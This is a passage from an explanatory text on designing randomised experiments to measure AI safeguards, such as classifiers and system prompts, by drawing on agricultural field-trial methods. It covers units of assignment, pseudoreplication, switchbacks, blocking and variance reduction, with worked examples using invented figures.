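| Message | There are more messages than anything else, and both arms get the same users and topics. | Earlier replies stay in the conversation, so each arm affects the other. A user can resend a refused message until it lands in the other arm. |
| Conversation | A grader can judge a whole exchange under one arm. | After a refusal, a user can open a new conversation and may draw the other arm. |
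| User | Each person gets a consistent service, and the company can follow changes in behaviour over weeks. | Some people have several accounts, and some accounts serve several people. |
| Organisation | Colleagues who share prompts and tools stay in the same arm. | Organisations are fewer than users, and the largest may send most of the traffic. |
| Region | Most people who know one another are in the same arm. | There are only a few regions, and they differ in language, law and news. |
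| Time window | The whole service is in one arm at a time, and the same users appear in both. | Effects carry over into the next window, and harm follows daily and weekly cycles. |

The unit of measurement has to fit the unit of assignment. Iowa Soybean Association staff warn farmers against harvesting 30-foot strips with a 40-foot header, the cutting front of the harvester, because each pass also cuts plants from the next strip. A company would make the same mistake if it assigned conversations to arms but counted complaints per account, since most regular users would have conversations in both.

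Two experiments on social platforms show what the choice of unit can do. Both tested measures against abusive or rule-breaking posts on live users.

In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) used discussions as the unit of assignment. For 29 days in 2016, software posted the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers. Everyone who opened a discussion saw the same page, so assigning individual commenters made little sense. The final analysis, published in 2019, covers 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Posting the rules made a newcomer's comment about 8 percentage points more likely to comply with them and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 per cent on average.

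Matias notes that moderators may therefore have removed more comments in total. Suppose half of all newcomer comments break the rules without the notice, so that 100 comments contain 50 violations. With the notice there would be 170 comments, and if 42 per cent of them broke the rules, there would be about 71 violations. A company that tracks only harm per conversation could miss such an increase.

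The statistical analysis must also match the unit of assignment. In a preliminary analysis, Matias (2016) modelled comments in the same discussion as related, because the experiment had assigned discussions rather than commenters. It remained unclear whether the notice changed how people behaved or who chose to comment.

An experiment that assigns people to groups at random can get closer to an answer. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt on Twitter that asked users to reconsider a reply before posting it. The software randomly assigned each user to the treatment or control group the first time they tried to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive, and kept them there for the rest of the six-week experiment. Among the 219,052 users, the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies per user and the control group 6.20, a reduction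 of 6.4 per cent. The total number of replies hardly changed.

Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. If Twitter had assigned tweets instead of users to the two arms, the same person would have had tweets in both. The prompts would have improved that person's control tweets too, so the experiment would have missed part of the effect. Following the same users for weeks also showed that they became more likely to post a reply unchanged each time the prompt came back. A test that lasted a few days could easily have overstated the long-run benefit.

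### Two safeguards in one trial

Farmers sometimes test two kinds of treatment in the same field. In a soybean trial that the Iowa Soybean Association describes, strips of different herbicides ran along the crop rows and fungicide strips ran across them, so each crossing got one combination of herbicide and fungicide. Statisticians call this a strip-plot design. A "strip trial", despite the similar name, has only one set of strips.

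A split-plot design also has two treatments, but applies them to plots of different sizes. In an example from Kyveryga and colleagues, a farmer ploughs some large strips, leaves others unploughed, and divides every strip into smaller plots for different seeds or fertiliser rates.

A strip-plot design suits two safeguards that are both hard to set separately for each user. A company could set the system prompt by region for a whole month and turn a classifier on and off everywhere on randomly chosen days, so that each region has days with and without the classifier. A split-plot design works better when only one of the safeguards is hard to set for each user. Suppose a company can change the model version only for a whole region but can set the classifier's threshold user by user. It sorts eight regions into four similar pairs and flips a coin in each pair to decide which region gets the new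 model. Within every region, it randomly gives half the users a threshold of 0.80 and the other half a stricter one of 0.60. The invented results below are harmful conversations per 100,000.

| Pair of regions | Old model, 0.80 | Old model, 0.60 | New model, 0.80 | New model, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
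| Mean | 15.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 11.25 |

To find the effect of the threshold, the analyst subtracts the harm in the stricter half of each region from the harm in the other half. The stricter threshold reduced harm by 3, 3, 4 and 2 in the old-model regions and by 1, 2, 1 and 0 in the new-model regions. The average reduction is 2, with a standard error of about 0.3.

To assess the model, the analyst averages the two halves of each region and then compares the regions within each pair. The new model's rate was lower by 1, 4.5 and 3.5 in three pairs and higher by 1 in the fourth. The average reduction is again 2, but the standard error is about 1.2, and a model with no effect would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The model seems as effective as the other safeguard, but the company has good evidence only for the other one.

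The design is also good for testing whether the safeguards overlap. The stricter threshold prevented 3 harmful conversations per 100,000 with the old model and only 1 with the new one. That difference of 2 has a standard error of about 0.6, because it too comes from comparisons within regions. If the company plans to give everyone the new model, it may decide that the stricter threshold is no longer worth the extra false alarms.

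### How much a conversation is worth

Suppose that each of the 16 rates in the table comes from 5 million conversations. An analyst who treats all 80 million as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for the effect of the model, instead of 1.2, and conclude that the new model certainly works, even though the company made only four random choices about which model to use. The extra conversations make each region's rate more precise, but they don't show how much the regions would have differed with the same model.

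The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. Hurlbert found it in 27 per cent of 176 published field experiments, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests.

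A simple formula gives the size of the problem when a company assigns whole organisations. Let m be the number of conversations per organisation. Let ρ, the intracluster correlation, measure how alike conversations from the same organisation are, with 0 meaning no more alike than any others and 1 meaning identical. The variance of the estimate is then larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor called the design effect:

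*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of ρ between 0.01 and 0.10 for trials that assign whole hospital sites or teaching programmes. If a company has 100,000 conversations, 1,000 from each of 100 organisations, then even the lowest of these values gives a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The conversations therefore carry about as much information as 9,100 independent ones.

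Collecting more conversations from the same organisations hardly helps. A million would be worth about 9,900 independent conversations, and the total could not exceed 10,000 however many were collected. The original 100,000 would be worth about 50,000 if they were spread over 1,000 organisations.

Differences in organisation size reduce the effective sample size further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients, accounts for this with a version of Kerry and Bland's formula: 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1). Here cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If a few big customers send most of the traffic and cv is 2, the same 100,000 conversations provide only as much information as about 2,000 independent ones.

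The value of ρ depends on the outcome. A value of 0.01 is plausible for something common, such as refusals, but for a harm that occurs in 12 of every 100,000 conversations, the same value would require enormous differences between organisations. If the organisations' rates had a standard deviation as large as their mean, ρ would be about 0.00012 and the design effect only 1.12. But measuring rare harms also takes far more conversations, and with 100,000 from each organisation the design effect would be 13. A company can estimate ρ from its logs before choosing a design, and can avoid much of the problem by assigning users within each organisation, so that every organisation appears in both arms.

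### Switching the whole service back and forth

A company can put its entire service in one arm at a time only if the experimental unit is a time window. The company turns the safeguard on for a while, then off, then on again, and compares the "on" windows with the "off" windows. Technology companies call this a switchback. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) traces the idea to farm experiments of the 1930s and 1940s.

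*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) explains switchback experiments using the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to test a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers get the new fares, those drivers will change the behaviour of drivers on the old ones. So the company treats the whole city as one unit and switches it between the old and new fares every hour or two for a couple of weeks. Two weeks of hourly windows give 336 assignments.

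The main difficulty is carry-over, where the arm in one window affects outcomes in later ones. Suppose a safeguard reduces the rate of harm from 12 to 8, but the rate is 10 for the first hour after any switch. If the company flips a coin every hour, half of the hours in each arm will follow an hour in the other arm. The averages will be 9 and 11, so the safeguard will appear to prevent 2 harmful conversations when it really prevents 4. With six-hour windows, the averages would be about 8.2 and 11.8, and leaving out the first hour of every window would remove the remaining error. But two weeks contain only 56 six-hour windows, so the estimate would rest on far fewer assignments than with hourly windows.

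Hu looks for a better compromise by making the length of each run random. The chance of switching is low until the carry-over from the last switch has passed and much higher after that. This design reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32 per cent compared with flipping a coin for each window of fixed length.

Severe carry-over can even make a helpful change look harmful. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) uses simulations to compare a plain analysis with more elaborate ones that use other data to narrow the margin of error. When carry-over was severe, the plain analysis reported a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction 11 per cent of the time. The most elaborate one did so 38 per cent of the time, because its estimate was biased but had a narrower margin of error.

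All of these remedies need carry-over to end. Bojinov and colleagues assume that the outcome depends only on the current window and a fixed number of earlier ones. This is reasonable for surge pricing, whose effects usually fade within an hour or two, but much less so for a chatbot with persistent memory, which stores notes from one conversation and uses them in later ones. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts while a safeguard is on, and the chatbot saves a note to treat the subject carefully, that note will still affect its replies next week, when the safeguard is off. As the "off" windows gradually fill with users the safeguard has already influenced, the measured effect will usually shrink. Suspensions also carry over, though for less time. A user suspended for 24 hours on Monday afternoon cannot produce any harm on Tuesday morning, whichever arm is running.

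Recent statistical work does not solve this. The tests in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) give only a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts, so they might show that it lasts more than three days but not that it stops after four. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) deals mainly with carry-over from one period to the next and leaves carry-over that never ends to future work.

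For a service with memory, assigning each user to one arm for the whole experiment is usually better. If the company must use time windows, it can keep two memory stores so that notes from "on" windows are unavailable in "off" windows, though this would not affect what users remember.

### The argument over balanced and random order

Whether the strips are pieces of land or pieces of time, the simplest order is to alternate treated and untreated strips. The Iowa Soybean Association shows how this can go wrong, using a test of a product called SuperCal 504 in four pairs of strips, with the untreated strip always immediately east of the treated one. The treated strips averaged about 77 bushels per acre and the untreated ones about 94, but yields also rose by roughly 16 bushels from each strip to the next going east. That trend could account for nearly all of the product's apparent harm.

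Gosset ("Student") favoured the order AB BA AB BA, where A and B are the two treatments. Both treatments then have the same average position, so a steady trend across the field cancels out. Coin flips don't guarantee this balance. With four pairs, they put the same treatment on the western side of every pair in one trial out of eight, on average.

Fisher objected that a layout like this provides no valid estimate of error. In the eight-plot field from earlier, the eastern plot in each pair of neighbours naturally yields 1 bushel more, and the new fertiliser (B) adds exactly 2. With the order AB BA AB BA, the four pairs show gains of 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average is 2, which is exactly right, but the scatter among the pairs gives a standard error of about 0.6, so the farmer would doubt the result more than he should. With AB AB AB AB, every pair shows a gain of 3. The average is 1 bushel too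 high, and because the standard error is zero, the farmer would be certain of it. In both layouts, the scatter between pairs is a poor guide to the error in the average. Choosing the order within each pair by coin toss makes the two correspond, on average over all the ways the coins could fall.

Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) examined the question in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, using data from the 500 wheat plots of the 1910 uniformity trial at Rothamsted. They laid out imaginary trials on rows of 20 neighbouring plots, with four replicates of each of five treatments, A to E. No treatment had any effect, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have found a difference (a false positive, or Type 1 error) in 5 per cent of the trials.

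| Order of treatments | False positives | Actual variance of a difference | Variance that the analysis estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random over all 20 plots | 5.2% | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Random within each block of five | 5.0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Reversing: ABCDE EDCBA ABCDE EDCBA | 10.0% | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| Repeating: ABCDE four times | 1.7% | 0.065 | 0.089 |

Both random layouts gave trustworthy results. The reversing order, which resembles "Student's" layout, produced twice as many false positives as it should have, because the analysis underestimated its error. Some comparisons were much worse, such as A against E, the two treatments at the ends of each block, where the rate was about 16 per cent. The repeating order had the smallest actual error of all, but the analysis overestimated that error, so a farmer who used it would miss real differences.

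These results support Fisher on validity and partly support "Student" on precision, since one of the two systematic orders was more precise than random blocks. The figures for the systematic orders are rough because they come from only 120 overlapping sets of plots, where 10.0 per cent means 12 false positives and 1.7 per cent means 2. But the researchers found broadly similar results in barley, wheat and rice fields in Germany, India and Burma.

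Opinion is still divided. Speed, writing about Fisher's 1926 paper, thought that "Student" was right in practice and that the gain in precision outweighed the theoretical fault. Piepho and colleagues recommend random order but accept mild restrictions on it. They listed 993 layouts in which every treatment has the same average position within its blocks and chose among them at random. This gave false positives 4.5 per cent of the time but was no more precise than ordinary random blocks. Fisher himself seems to have been willing to allow some exceptions to pure chance. When a colleague asked what he would do if a random draw produced a well-known regular pattern, he said he thought he would draw again.

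Many farmers still use systematic strips, for good practical reasons. A driver who follows a regular pattern is less likely to put a treatment on the wrong strip. A planter with one variety in its left half and another in its right automatically produces the order AB BA AB BA, because left and right swap each time it turns round. Cao, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials*, also found regular layouts better for mapping the best rate of an input across a field when the yield rises with the rate and then levels off or falls. They found no significant difference when the response was a straight line.

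Most of the practical reasons for switching groups in a regular order don't apply to an AI service, because software can follow a random schedule as easily and can record which arm handled each request. The exception is a slow change, such as OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o, which took a day and would rule out an hourly switchback. A company can avoid this problem by keeping both versions running and using a router to switch between them.

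The company can also borrow the compromise of restricted randomisation. In a four-week test with daily switching, it might allow only schedules that give each arm two Mondays, two Tuesdays and so on, which leaves 279,936 to draw from. The analysis should then compare the real result with what the other permitted schedules would have given.

### Testing a schedule on old logs

A company can repeat the Rothamsted exercise with its own records. It takes several months of graded conversations from a time when it was not running the experiment and applies the planned design to them. If the plan is to switch daily for four weeks, the analyst labels the days of a past four-week stretch A or B following the schedule, although everyone got the same service on any given day. The analyst then runs the planned analysis and records the difference between the arms, its standard error and whether it is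 statistically significant. Repeating this with many start dates and many random draws of the schedule gives a large number of A/A tests with little extra work.

Across the repetitions, the average difference should be close to zero, about 5 per cent of the results should be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the spread of the differences should match the reported standard errors. If the false positive rate is 15 per cent, the company should change the design or the analysis before it tests a real safeguard. As in the wheat study, overlapping stretches of time are not independent, so repetitions drawn from half a year of logs give a less precise answer than the same number of independent ones would.

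This check would expose a schedule that lines up with a cycle in the traffic. Hu gives the example of a company that alternates between arms every hour. A day has an even number of hours, so 8 to 9 a.m. falls in the same arm every day, and a morning peak looks like an effect of the treatment.

Alternating days are less obviously dangerous. Because a week has an odd number of days, the arms swap weekdays each week and balance after two weeks. They stay unbalanced if the test lasts only one week or the team restarts the pattern every Monday. Suppose the rate of harm is 10 per 100,000 on most days and 18 on Sundays. Arm A runs on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday and averages 12, while arm B runs on the other three days and averages 10. A safeguard that does nothing will seem to change the rate by 2, and if the pattern restarts every week, a year of data will not remove the error. If the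 team applied the same weekly schedule to logs from before the safeguard existed, the gap of 2 would appear repeatedly there too.

The check can also reveal that a design has too few units. In Pankratev's simulations with ten or fewer regions, a standard method for data grouped by region gave 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true effect only about 82 per cent of the time. A company with eight regions would see this in its logs as too many false positives.

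Old logs cannot show carry-over, because the safeguard was not being switched on and off when the company collected them. Piepho and colleagues point out the same limitation in the wheat data, since plots that all received the same treatment cannot show how different treatments affect their neighbours. The company also cannot test the switching system with old logs, so it needs to run an A/A test on live traffic. If one arm ends up with noticeably fewer users or missing records, the assignment or the logging is faulty, and the company can fix it before anyone's safety depends on the result.

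## Blocking on differences between users, uses and periods

Random assignment makes the arms of an experiment alike on average, but any single assignment can still leave them quite different. Suppose an AI service handles two kinds of conversation. Companion chats, in which people talk to the chatbot as they would to a friend, turn harmful 2 per cent of the time, and coding chats 0.1 per cent. The company tests a safeguard that has no effect. By chance, companion chats make up 30 per cent of conversations in the arm without the safeguard and 20 per cent in the arm with it.

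| | Harm without the safeguard | Harm with the safeguard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chats | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Coding chats | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| All conversations | 0.67% | 0.48% | 0.19 percentage points |

The useless safeguard seems to prevent more than a quarter of the harm only because the two groups have different mixes of conversations. Their shares of companion chats differ by 10 percentage points, and the harm rates of companion chats and other chats differ by 1.9 points. Multiplying the two differences gives the whole gap of 0.19 points.

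To block on kind of use, the company sorts its units into companion and coding before the test and randomly assigns half of each kind to each arm. Companion chats then make up 25 per cent of each arm, and both arms have a harm rate of 0.575 per cent, so the false gap disappears.

The danger is greatest when there are few units. If the company assigns 20,000 conversations independently, the arms' shares of companion chats will typically differ by only about 0.6 percentage points, which changes the gap in harm by about 0.01 points. Suppose instead that it assigns 20 equal-sized organisations, five running companion apps and 15 running coding tools. At best, the companion apps split three to two, which gives the 30 and 20 per cent shares in the example. In about 30 per cent of draws the split is four to one or worse, and this imbalance alone makes the safeguard seem to change the harm rate by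 at least 0.57 points. A correct margin of error accounts for such draws, but it is so wide that the test could easily miss a safeguard that works.

### The model behind a block design

Agronomists call this layout a randomised complete block design. "Complete" means that every arm appears in every block. The usual model for it is:

*y = overall mean + block effect + arm effect + error*

Here y is the result for one unit, such as an organisation's harm rate. In the example, the overall mean is 0.575 per cent, the block effect is +1.425 points for companion apps and −0.475 for coding tools, and the arm effect is zero. Each block contains both arms, so the block effect cancels when the analyst compares the arms. An analysis without the block term would count the large difference between companion apps and coding tools as error, and the arms would have to differ by much more for the analyst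 to distinguish their difference from chance.

Fisher illustrated the gain from blocking with a uniformity trial on a row of 20 plots of mangolds, a root crop. He divided the row into four blocks of five neighbouring plots. Differences between the block averages accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in yield. When Piepho and colleagues assigned five imaginary treatments to these plots, the standard error of a difference between two treatments was 87.8 pounds without blocks and 62.7 with them. A farmer without blocks would need nearly twice as many plots to get the same precision. Each standard error comes from a single random layout, so the comparison is only a rough guide. In the Rothamsted wheat data, over many layouts, blocks reduced the variance by a fifth.

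Blocking helps more when more of the variation lies between blocks. In the example, the kind of use explains only about 1 per cent of the variation among single conversations, because most companion chats are harmless too. Blocking by use would therefore hardly improve a test that assigns conversations one by one. Among organisations that each send 100,000 conversations, the kind of use would explain nearly all of the variation, although real organisations would also differ in other ways.

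### Choosing the blocks

A good blocking variable predicts harm and is available before the test starts.

| Variable | Why harm may vary with it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Product surface, such as an app or a programming interface | Different people use each one, often with different safeguards | One person may use several |
| Language | Safeguards may work less well in languages with little training data | Some languages have few users |
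| Kind of use | Companion chats and coding carry different risks | Many people do both |
| Account age | New accounts may include people returning after a ban | New accounts have no history |
| Earlier risk signals | People whom a classifier has flagged before may be more likely to cause harm again | The signal depends on the classifier in use at the time |
| Time period | Harm follows daily, weekly and school cycles | A block of time must be long enough to contain both arms |

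Time periods matter most in a switchback, where a company might treat each week as a block and assign some days in that week to each arm. If the company assigns users instead of days, both arms run on the same days, and the main concern is that users who join in different weeks may differ.

The company has to measure every blocking variable before it assigns the arms, because the safeguard can change anything measured afterwards. Suppose the control arm has 1,000 companion chats, 20 of them harmful. The safeguard discourages such chats, so its arm has 600, with 15 harmful. The number of harmful chats has fallen by a quarter, but the rate among companion chats has risen from 2 to 2.5 per cent. An analyst who sorted conversations by what happened during the test could conclude that the safeguard did harm. Sorting users by what they did in the month before the test avoids this error.

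A company can block existing accounts because it has a list of them. New accounts arrive one at a time and need an arm immediately, which rules out ordinary blocking, as *Online Balanced Experimental Design* (2022) points out. In 1971 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed assigning each new unit with a biased coin, weighted towards the arm with fewer units so far. To balance the arms within each language or product, a company could use a separate coin for each one. Many online platforms assign users with a hash function, a formula that turns an account number and a seed number into an arm. According to *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021), platforms can use historical data to find a seed that gives groups with no significant difference.

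Each extra variable multiplies the number of blocks. Four products, ten languages, five kinds of use, three account ages and three risk levels make 1,800 blocks. In a test on 2,000 organisations, many blocks would contain only one organisation and allow no comparison. *Kernel Discrepancy-Based Rerandomization for Controlled Experiments* (2019) notes that blocking works best with one or two categorical variables. With continuous variables, the experimenter must first group similar units. One solution is to use old logs to predict a single risk score from all the variables, and block on that score.

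Blocking on something irrelevant usually does little harm. Pashley and Miratrix (2020), in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, simulated experiments with eight blocks of 10 to 20 units. When every block had the same share of its units in the treatment arm, the worst possible blocks increased the variance by about 7 per cent, while the best reduced it by almost 92 per cent. When the share varied from block to block, the worst blocks increased the variance by 30 per cent, because some units then count for much more than others. They therefore advise against blocking on variables unlikely to be related to the outcome.

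They also tested what happens when experimenters misunderstand blocking and make the blocks resemble one another, instead of making the units within each block alike. When the blocking variable strongly predicted the outcome, this mistake increased the standard error by about 10 per cent compared with no blocking, whereas blocks of similar units reduced it by about 92 per cent.

Blocking also leaves less information for estimating the error, which matters when there are very few units. Eight organisations give six degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the error) without blocks, but only three if the company sorts them into four pairs. A 95 per cent confidence interval then extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.45, so pairing has to reduce the standard error by 23 per cent just to keep the interval the same width. With 40 organisations,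 a reduction of about 3 per cent is enough. SARE, a US programme for research on sustainable agriculture, advises farmers to use four to six blocks for most on-farm work.

The analysis has to use the same blocks as the design. If a company puts three companion apps in one arm and two in the other, it should compare harm within each kind of organisation and then average the differences, weighting each kind by its size. If it compares the two arms' overall rates instead, the false gap of 0.19 points will reappear.

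### Adjusting for differences after the test

An analyst can also correct for differences between units when analysing the results. The mangold yields fell along the row, even within blocks, so Fisher suggested including each plot's position in the analysis. This reduced the standard error of a difference from 62.7 to 49.7, about as much as 60 per cent more replicates would have. In the layout without blocks, adjusting for position gave a standard error of 47.3. A straight line happened to describe that row well, but adjusting for position did not help in the wheat data.

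For an online service, the most useful equivalent of a plot's position is often the user's own past behaviour. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method called CUPED, which subtracts the part of the gap between the arms that past behaviour predicts:

*adjusted difference = difference during the test − θ × difference before the test*

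The coefficient θ is the slope of the line that predicts a unit's result during the test from its result before. Suppose the organisations that will get a safeguard have 14 harmful conversations per 100,000 in the month before the test, and the control group has 12. During the test the rates are 11 and 12, so the safeguard seems to prevent only 1 harmful conversation per 100,000. If θ is 0.8, the adjusted estimate is a reduction of 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Difference-in-differences would subtract the whole of the earlier gap and give a reduction of 3, which is too large if part of that gap was due to chance and would have disappeared anyway.

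If ρ is the correlation between results before and during the test, the best choice of θ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, Deng and colleagues reduced the variance by about 50 per cent, as much as doubling the number of users would. That requires a correlation of about 0.7. For rare harms, the correlation for individual users is probably much lower, since most people have no harmful conversations in either month. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce the variance by only 1 per cent. The correlation should be higher for organisations, because their rates are averages over many conversations.

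A common version of CUPED estimates one θ for both arms together. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that this more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1 per cent of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The problem can arise when the treatment affects some users more than others, as a good classifier may. If the classifier stops nearly all the harm from the riskiest users, past harm will still predict present harm in the control arm but hardly at all in the treatment arm. Estimating θ separately for each arm solves the problem in large samples.

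Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, extend the method to switchbacks. They predict each window's result from several earlier values, the hour of day and its region or other cluster. They make each prediction with a model fitted to other parts of the data, to avoid exaggerating the gain.

Post-stratification is closer to blocking. The analyst sorts users into groups after the test, using information from before it, and compares the arms within each group. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes one online service's rules for doing this. Its experimenters fix the boundaries between groups before the analysis, reject the result if any group has fewer than 50 users, and show the unadjusted result with the adjusted one. Many safeguards are aimed at a small group of extreme users, and the experimenters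 advise against the method for features of that kind because the adjustment gives those users too little weight.

In large samples, post-stratification reduces the variance about as much as blocking on the same variable, but blocking is safer in small ones. In the test with 20 organisations, about 3 per cent of unblocked draws put all five companion apps in the same arm. The analyst then cannot estimate the safeguard's effect on companion apps, even with later adjustment, without assuming that they behave like the coding tools. Blocking also leaves the analyst less freedom to try several adjustments and report the most favourable result. A company can do both by blocking on one or two strong predictors and adjusting for others that it has listed in advance.

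### Effects that vary across a field

The block model assumes that a treatment has the same effect in every block. This may be nearly true for small plots in one corner of a field, but a strip several hundred metres long can cross soils that respond quite differently. *Statistical analysis of comparative experiments based on large strip on-farm trials* (Stefanova, Brown and colleagues, 2023) argues that small-plot methods are unsuitable for large trials because they ignore this variation. Farmers can now act on the variation because modern machinery can vary the fertiliser rate within a field. Bramley and colleagues say that both treatments may be useful, each in different places.

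Some statistical models therefore estimate a separate effect for each location (*Assessment of design and analysis frameworks for on-farm experimentation*, 2020), while others divide the field into zones. *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial* (Cao, Rakshit and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on simulated strip trials of nitrogen fertiliser. When the response changed gradually across the field, a model that gave nearby readings the most weight mapped it more accurately than a single average did. But in short trials with few replicates, the single average was the best estimate for every part of the field.

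The position of the zone boundaries mattered a great deal. Cao and colleagues simulated a field with four zones of unequal size, where a kilogram of nitrogen added 3, 6, 9 or 12 kilograms of grain depending on the zone. Compared with using the correct zones, the error of the map was 2.7 times as large when they divided the field into four equal slices and 7.1 times as large when they ignored the zones. Splitting each true zone in half increased the error by only 24 per cent. A slice that crosses a boundary averages two different effects, and more replicates cannot separate them. An AI company faces the same problem if it divides users into convenient groups of equal size. A group that mixes teenagers with adults could show a moderate benefit when the safeguard helps only one of them.

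Bramley and colleagues question whether randomising treatments across zones achieves much when the farmer already knows that the zones differ. As a compromise, the farmer can use each known zone as a block and randomise the order of treatments within it.

### When a safeguard helps one group and burdens another

To allow for different effects, the analyst adds another term to the model:

*y = overall mean + block effect + arm effect + arm-by-block interaction + error*

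The interaction is the amount by which the effect in one block differs from the average effect. An analyst cannot tell it apart from chance if every block has just one unit per arm, as in on-farm trials with only one replicate per farm.

Suppose a company tests a stricter classifier for conversations about suicide and drug overdoses. In the invented results below, each pair of figures gives the rate without the stricter classifier, then the rate with it.

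| Group | Share of conversations | Harmful conversations | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 25% | 2%, 1% | 0.5%, 1% |
| Health workers | 5% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 1%, 9% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 0.575%, 0.325% | 0.245%, 0.77% |

On average, harm falls by more than 40 per cent and wrongful blocks rise by about half a percentage point. But health workers bear three-quarters of the increase in wrongful blocks and get no reduction in harm. The company might keep the stricter classifier for companion users and leave verified health workers on the old one.

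Whether a safeguard's effect differs between groups can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of harmful conversations everywhere, from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 among companion users and from 2 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,000 among coders. There is then an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. The company should choose the scale before the test. Percentage points are usually better for deciding where a safeguard is worth using, because they measure how much harm it prevents.

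An experiment large enough to measure an average effect is often too small to compare groups. If users fall into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves' effects is twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many users as detecting the average effect itself. The problem is worse for small groups. Suppose the overall effect is four times its standard error, which is strong evidence. In a group with a tenth of the users and the same effect, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large, so the chance of a significant result is only about one in four. A company that concludes from a non-significant result that the safeguard doesn't work for this group will usually be wrong.

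The farm results are too encouraging about detecting effects within small groups of AI users. Cao and colleagues found that the chance of detecting an effect in each zone stayed high even with ten zones, but they simulated a large response to nitrogen, and even a short zone allowed close comparisons between neighbouring strips. A small group of users may produce only a handful of cases of a rare harm.

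Testing many groups also produces false alarms. In the simulations with no true effect, the chance of a significant result in at least one zone rose from 10 per cent with two zones to 38 per cent with ten. With 20 independent groups it would be 64 per cent. Suppose a company tests 100 groups, the safeguard has a real effect in ten of them, and each test has a one-in-four chance of detecting a real effect. On average the company will find 2.5 real effects and 4.5 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its findings will be false.

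The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten zones, each zone's test would use a threshold of 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. In the same simulations, the correction reduced the chance of at least one false alarm to between 4 and 7 per cent. Cao and colleagues also suggest testing the interaction as a whole first, and testing individual zones only if that result is significant.

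Either remedy makes it easier to miss a small group that the safeguard hurts. A company can name in advance the few groups it is most worried about and reserve most of its statistical power for them. If another group shows signs of harm, the company can run a second experiment on that group alone, with a single test and enough users to tell whether the safeguard hurts them.

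## Small replicated tests by replay, shadow running and small live groups

Live experiments are slow, and each one gives some users a version that may be worse. A company with ten candidate safeguards cannot test each one on live traffic for a month. Plant breeders with hundreds of new varieties have a similar problem, so they start with small plots at a research station and take only the best few to farms.

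### What small plots gain and lose

A small plot might cover 50 square metres, and a strip that runs the length of a field is a few hundred times larger. One hectare of even ground has room for 40 treatments with five replicates each, not counting the paths. The same trained staff sow, spray and harvest every plot with purpose-built machines.

In 1938 the statistician Hugh Fairfield Smith used uniformity trials to work out how plot size affects precision:

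*V(x) = V(1) / xᵇ*

V(1) is the variance in yield per unit area among plots of one unit, and V(x) is the variance among plots of x units. In real fields, the exponent b lies between 0 and 1, depending on how alike neighbouring ground is. If the yields of neighbouring units were unrelated, b would be 1, and a plot of 16 units would have a sixteenth of the variance of a one-unit plot. A bigger plot would be no more precise than a small one if neighbouring units were identical, in which case b would be 0.

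Suppose b is 0.5 and each treatment gets 64 units of land, scattered at random over the field. The researchers could use four plots of 16 units or 64 plots of one unit. Each large plot has a quarter of the variance of a small one, but there are a sixteenth as many, so the treatment's average has four times the variance. Smaller plots therefore give a more precise average for the same area, until they are so small that marking out and harvesting each one costs more than the extra precision is worth. If those fixed costs per plot equal the cost of working k units of land, the best plot size is kb/(1 − b) units, which is k when b is 0.5.

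Each large strip, however, gives a more precise result than a small plot. University of Delaware's *Small vs Large Plot Studies on Fungicides and Yield* describes an Iowa State comparison of 230 strip trials and 49 small-plot trials. The average yield gains from fungicide were similar, but to detect a given gain across 12 locations, researchers would need three replicates per location with strips and seven with small plots. Seven small plots still take up far less land than three strips.

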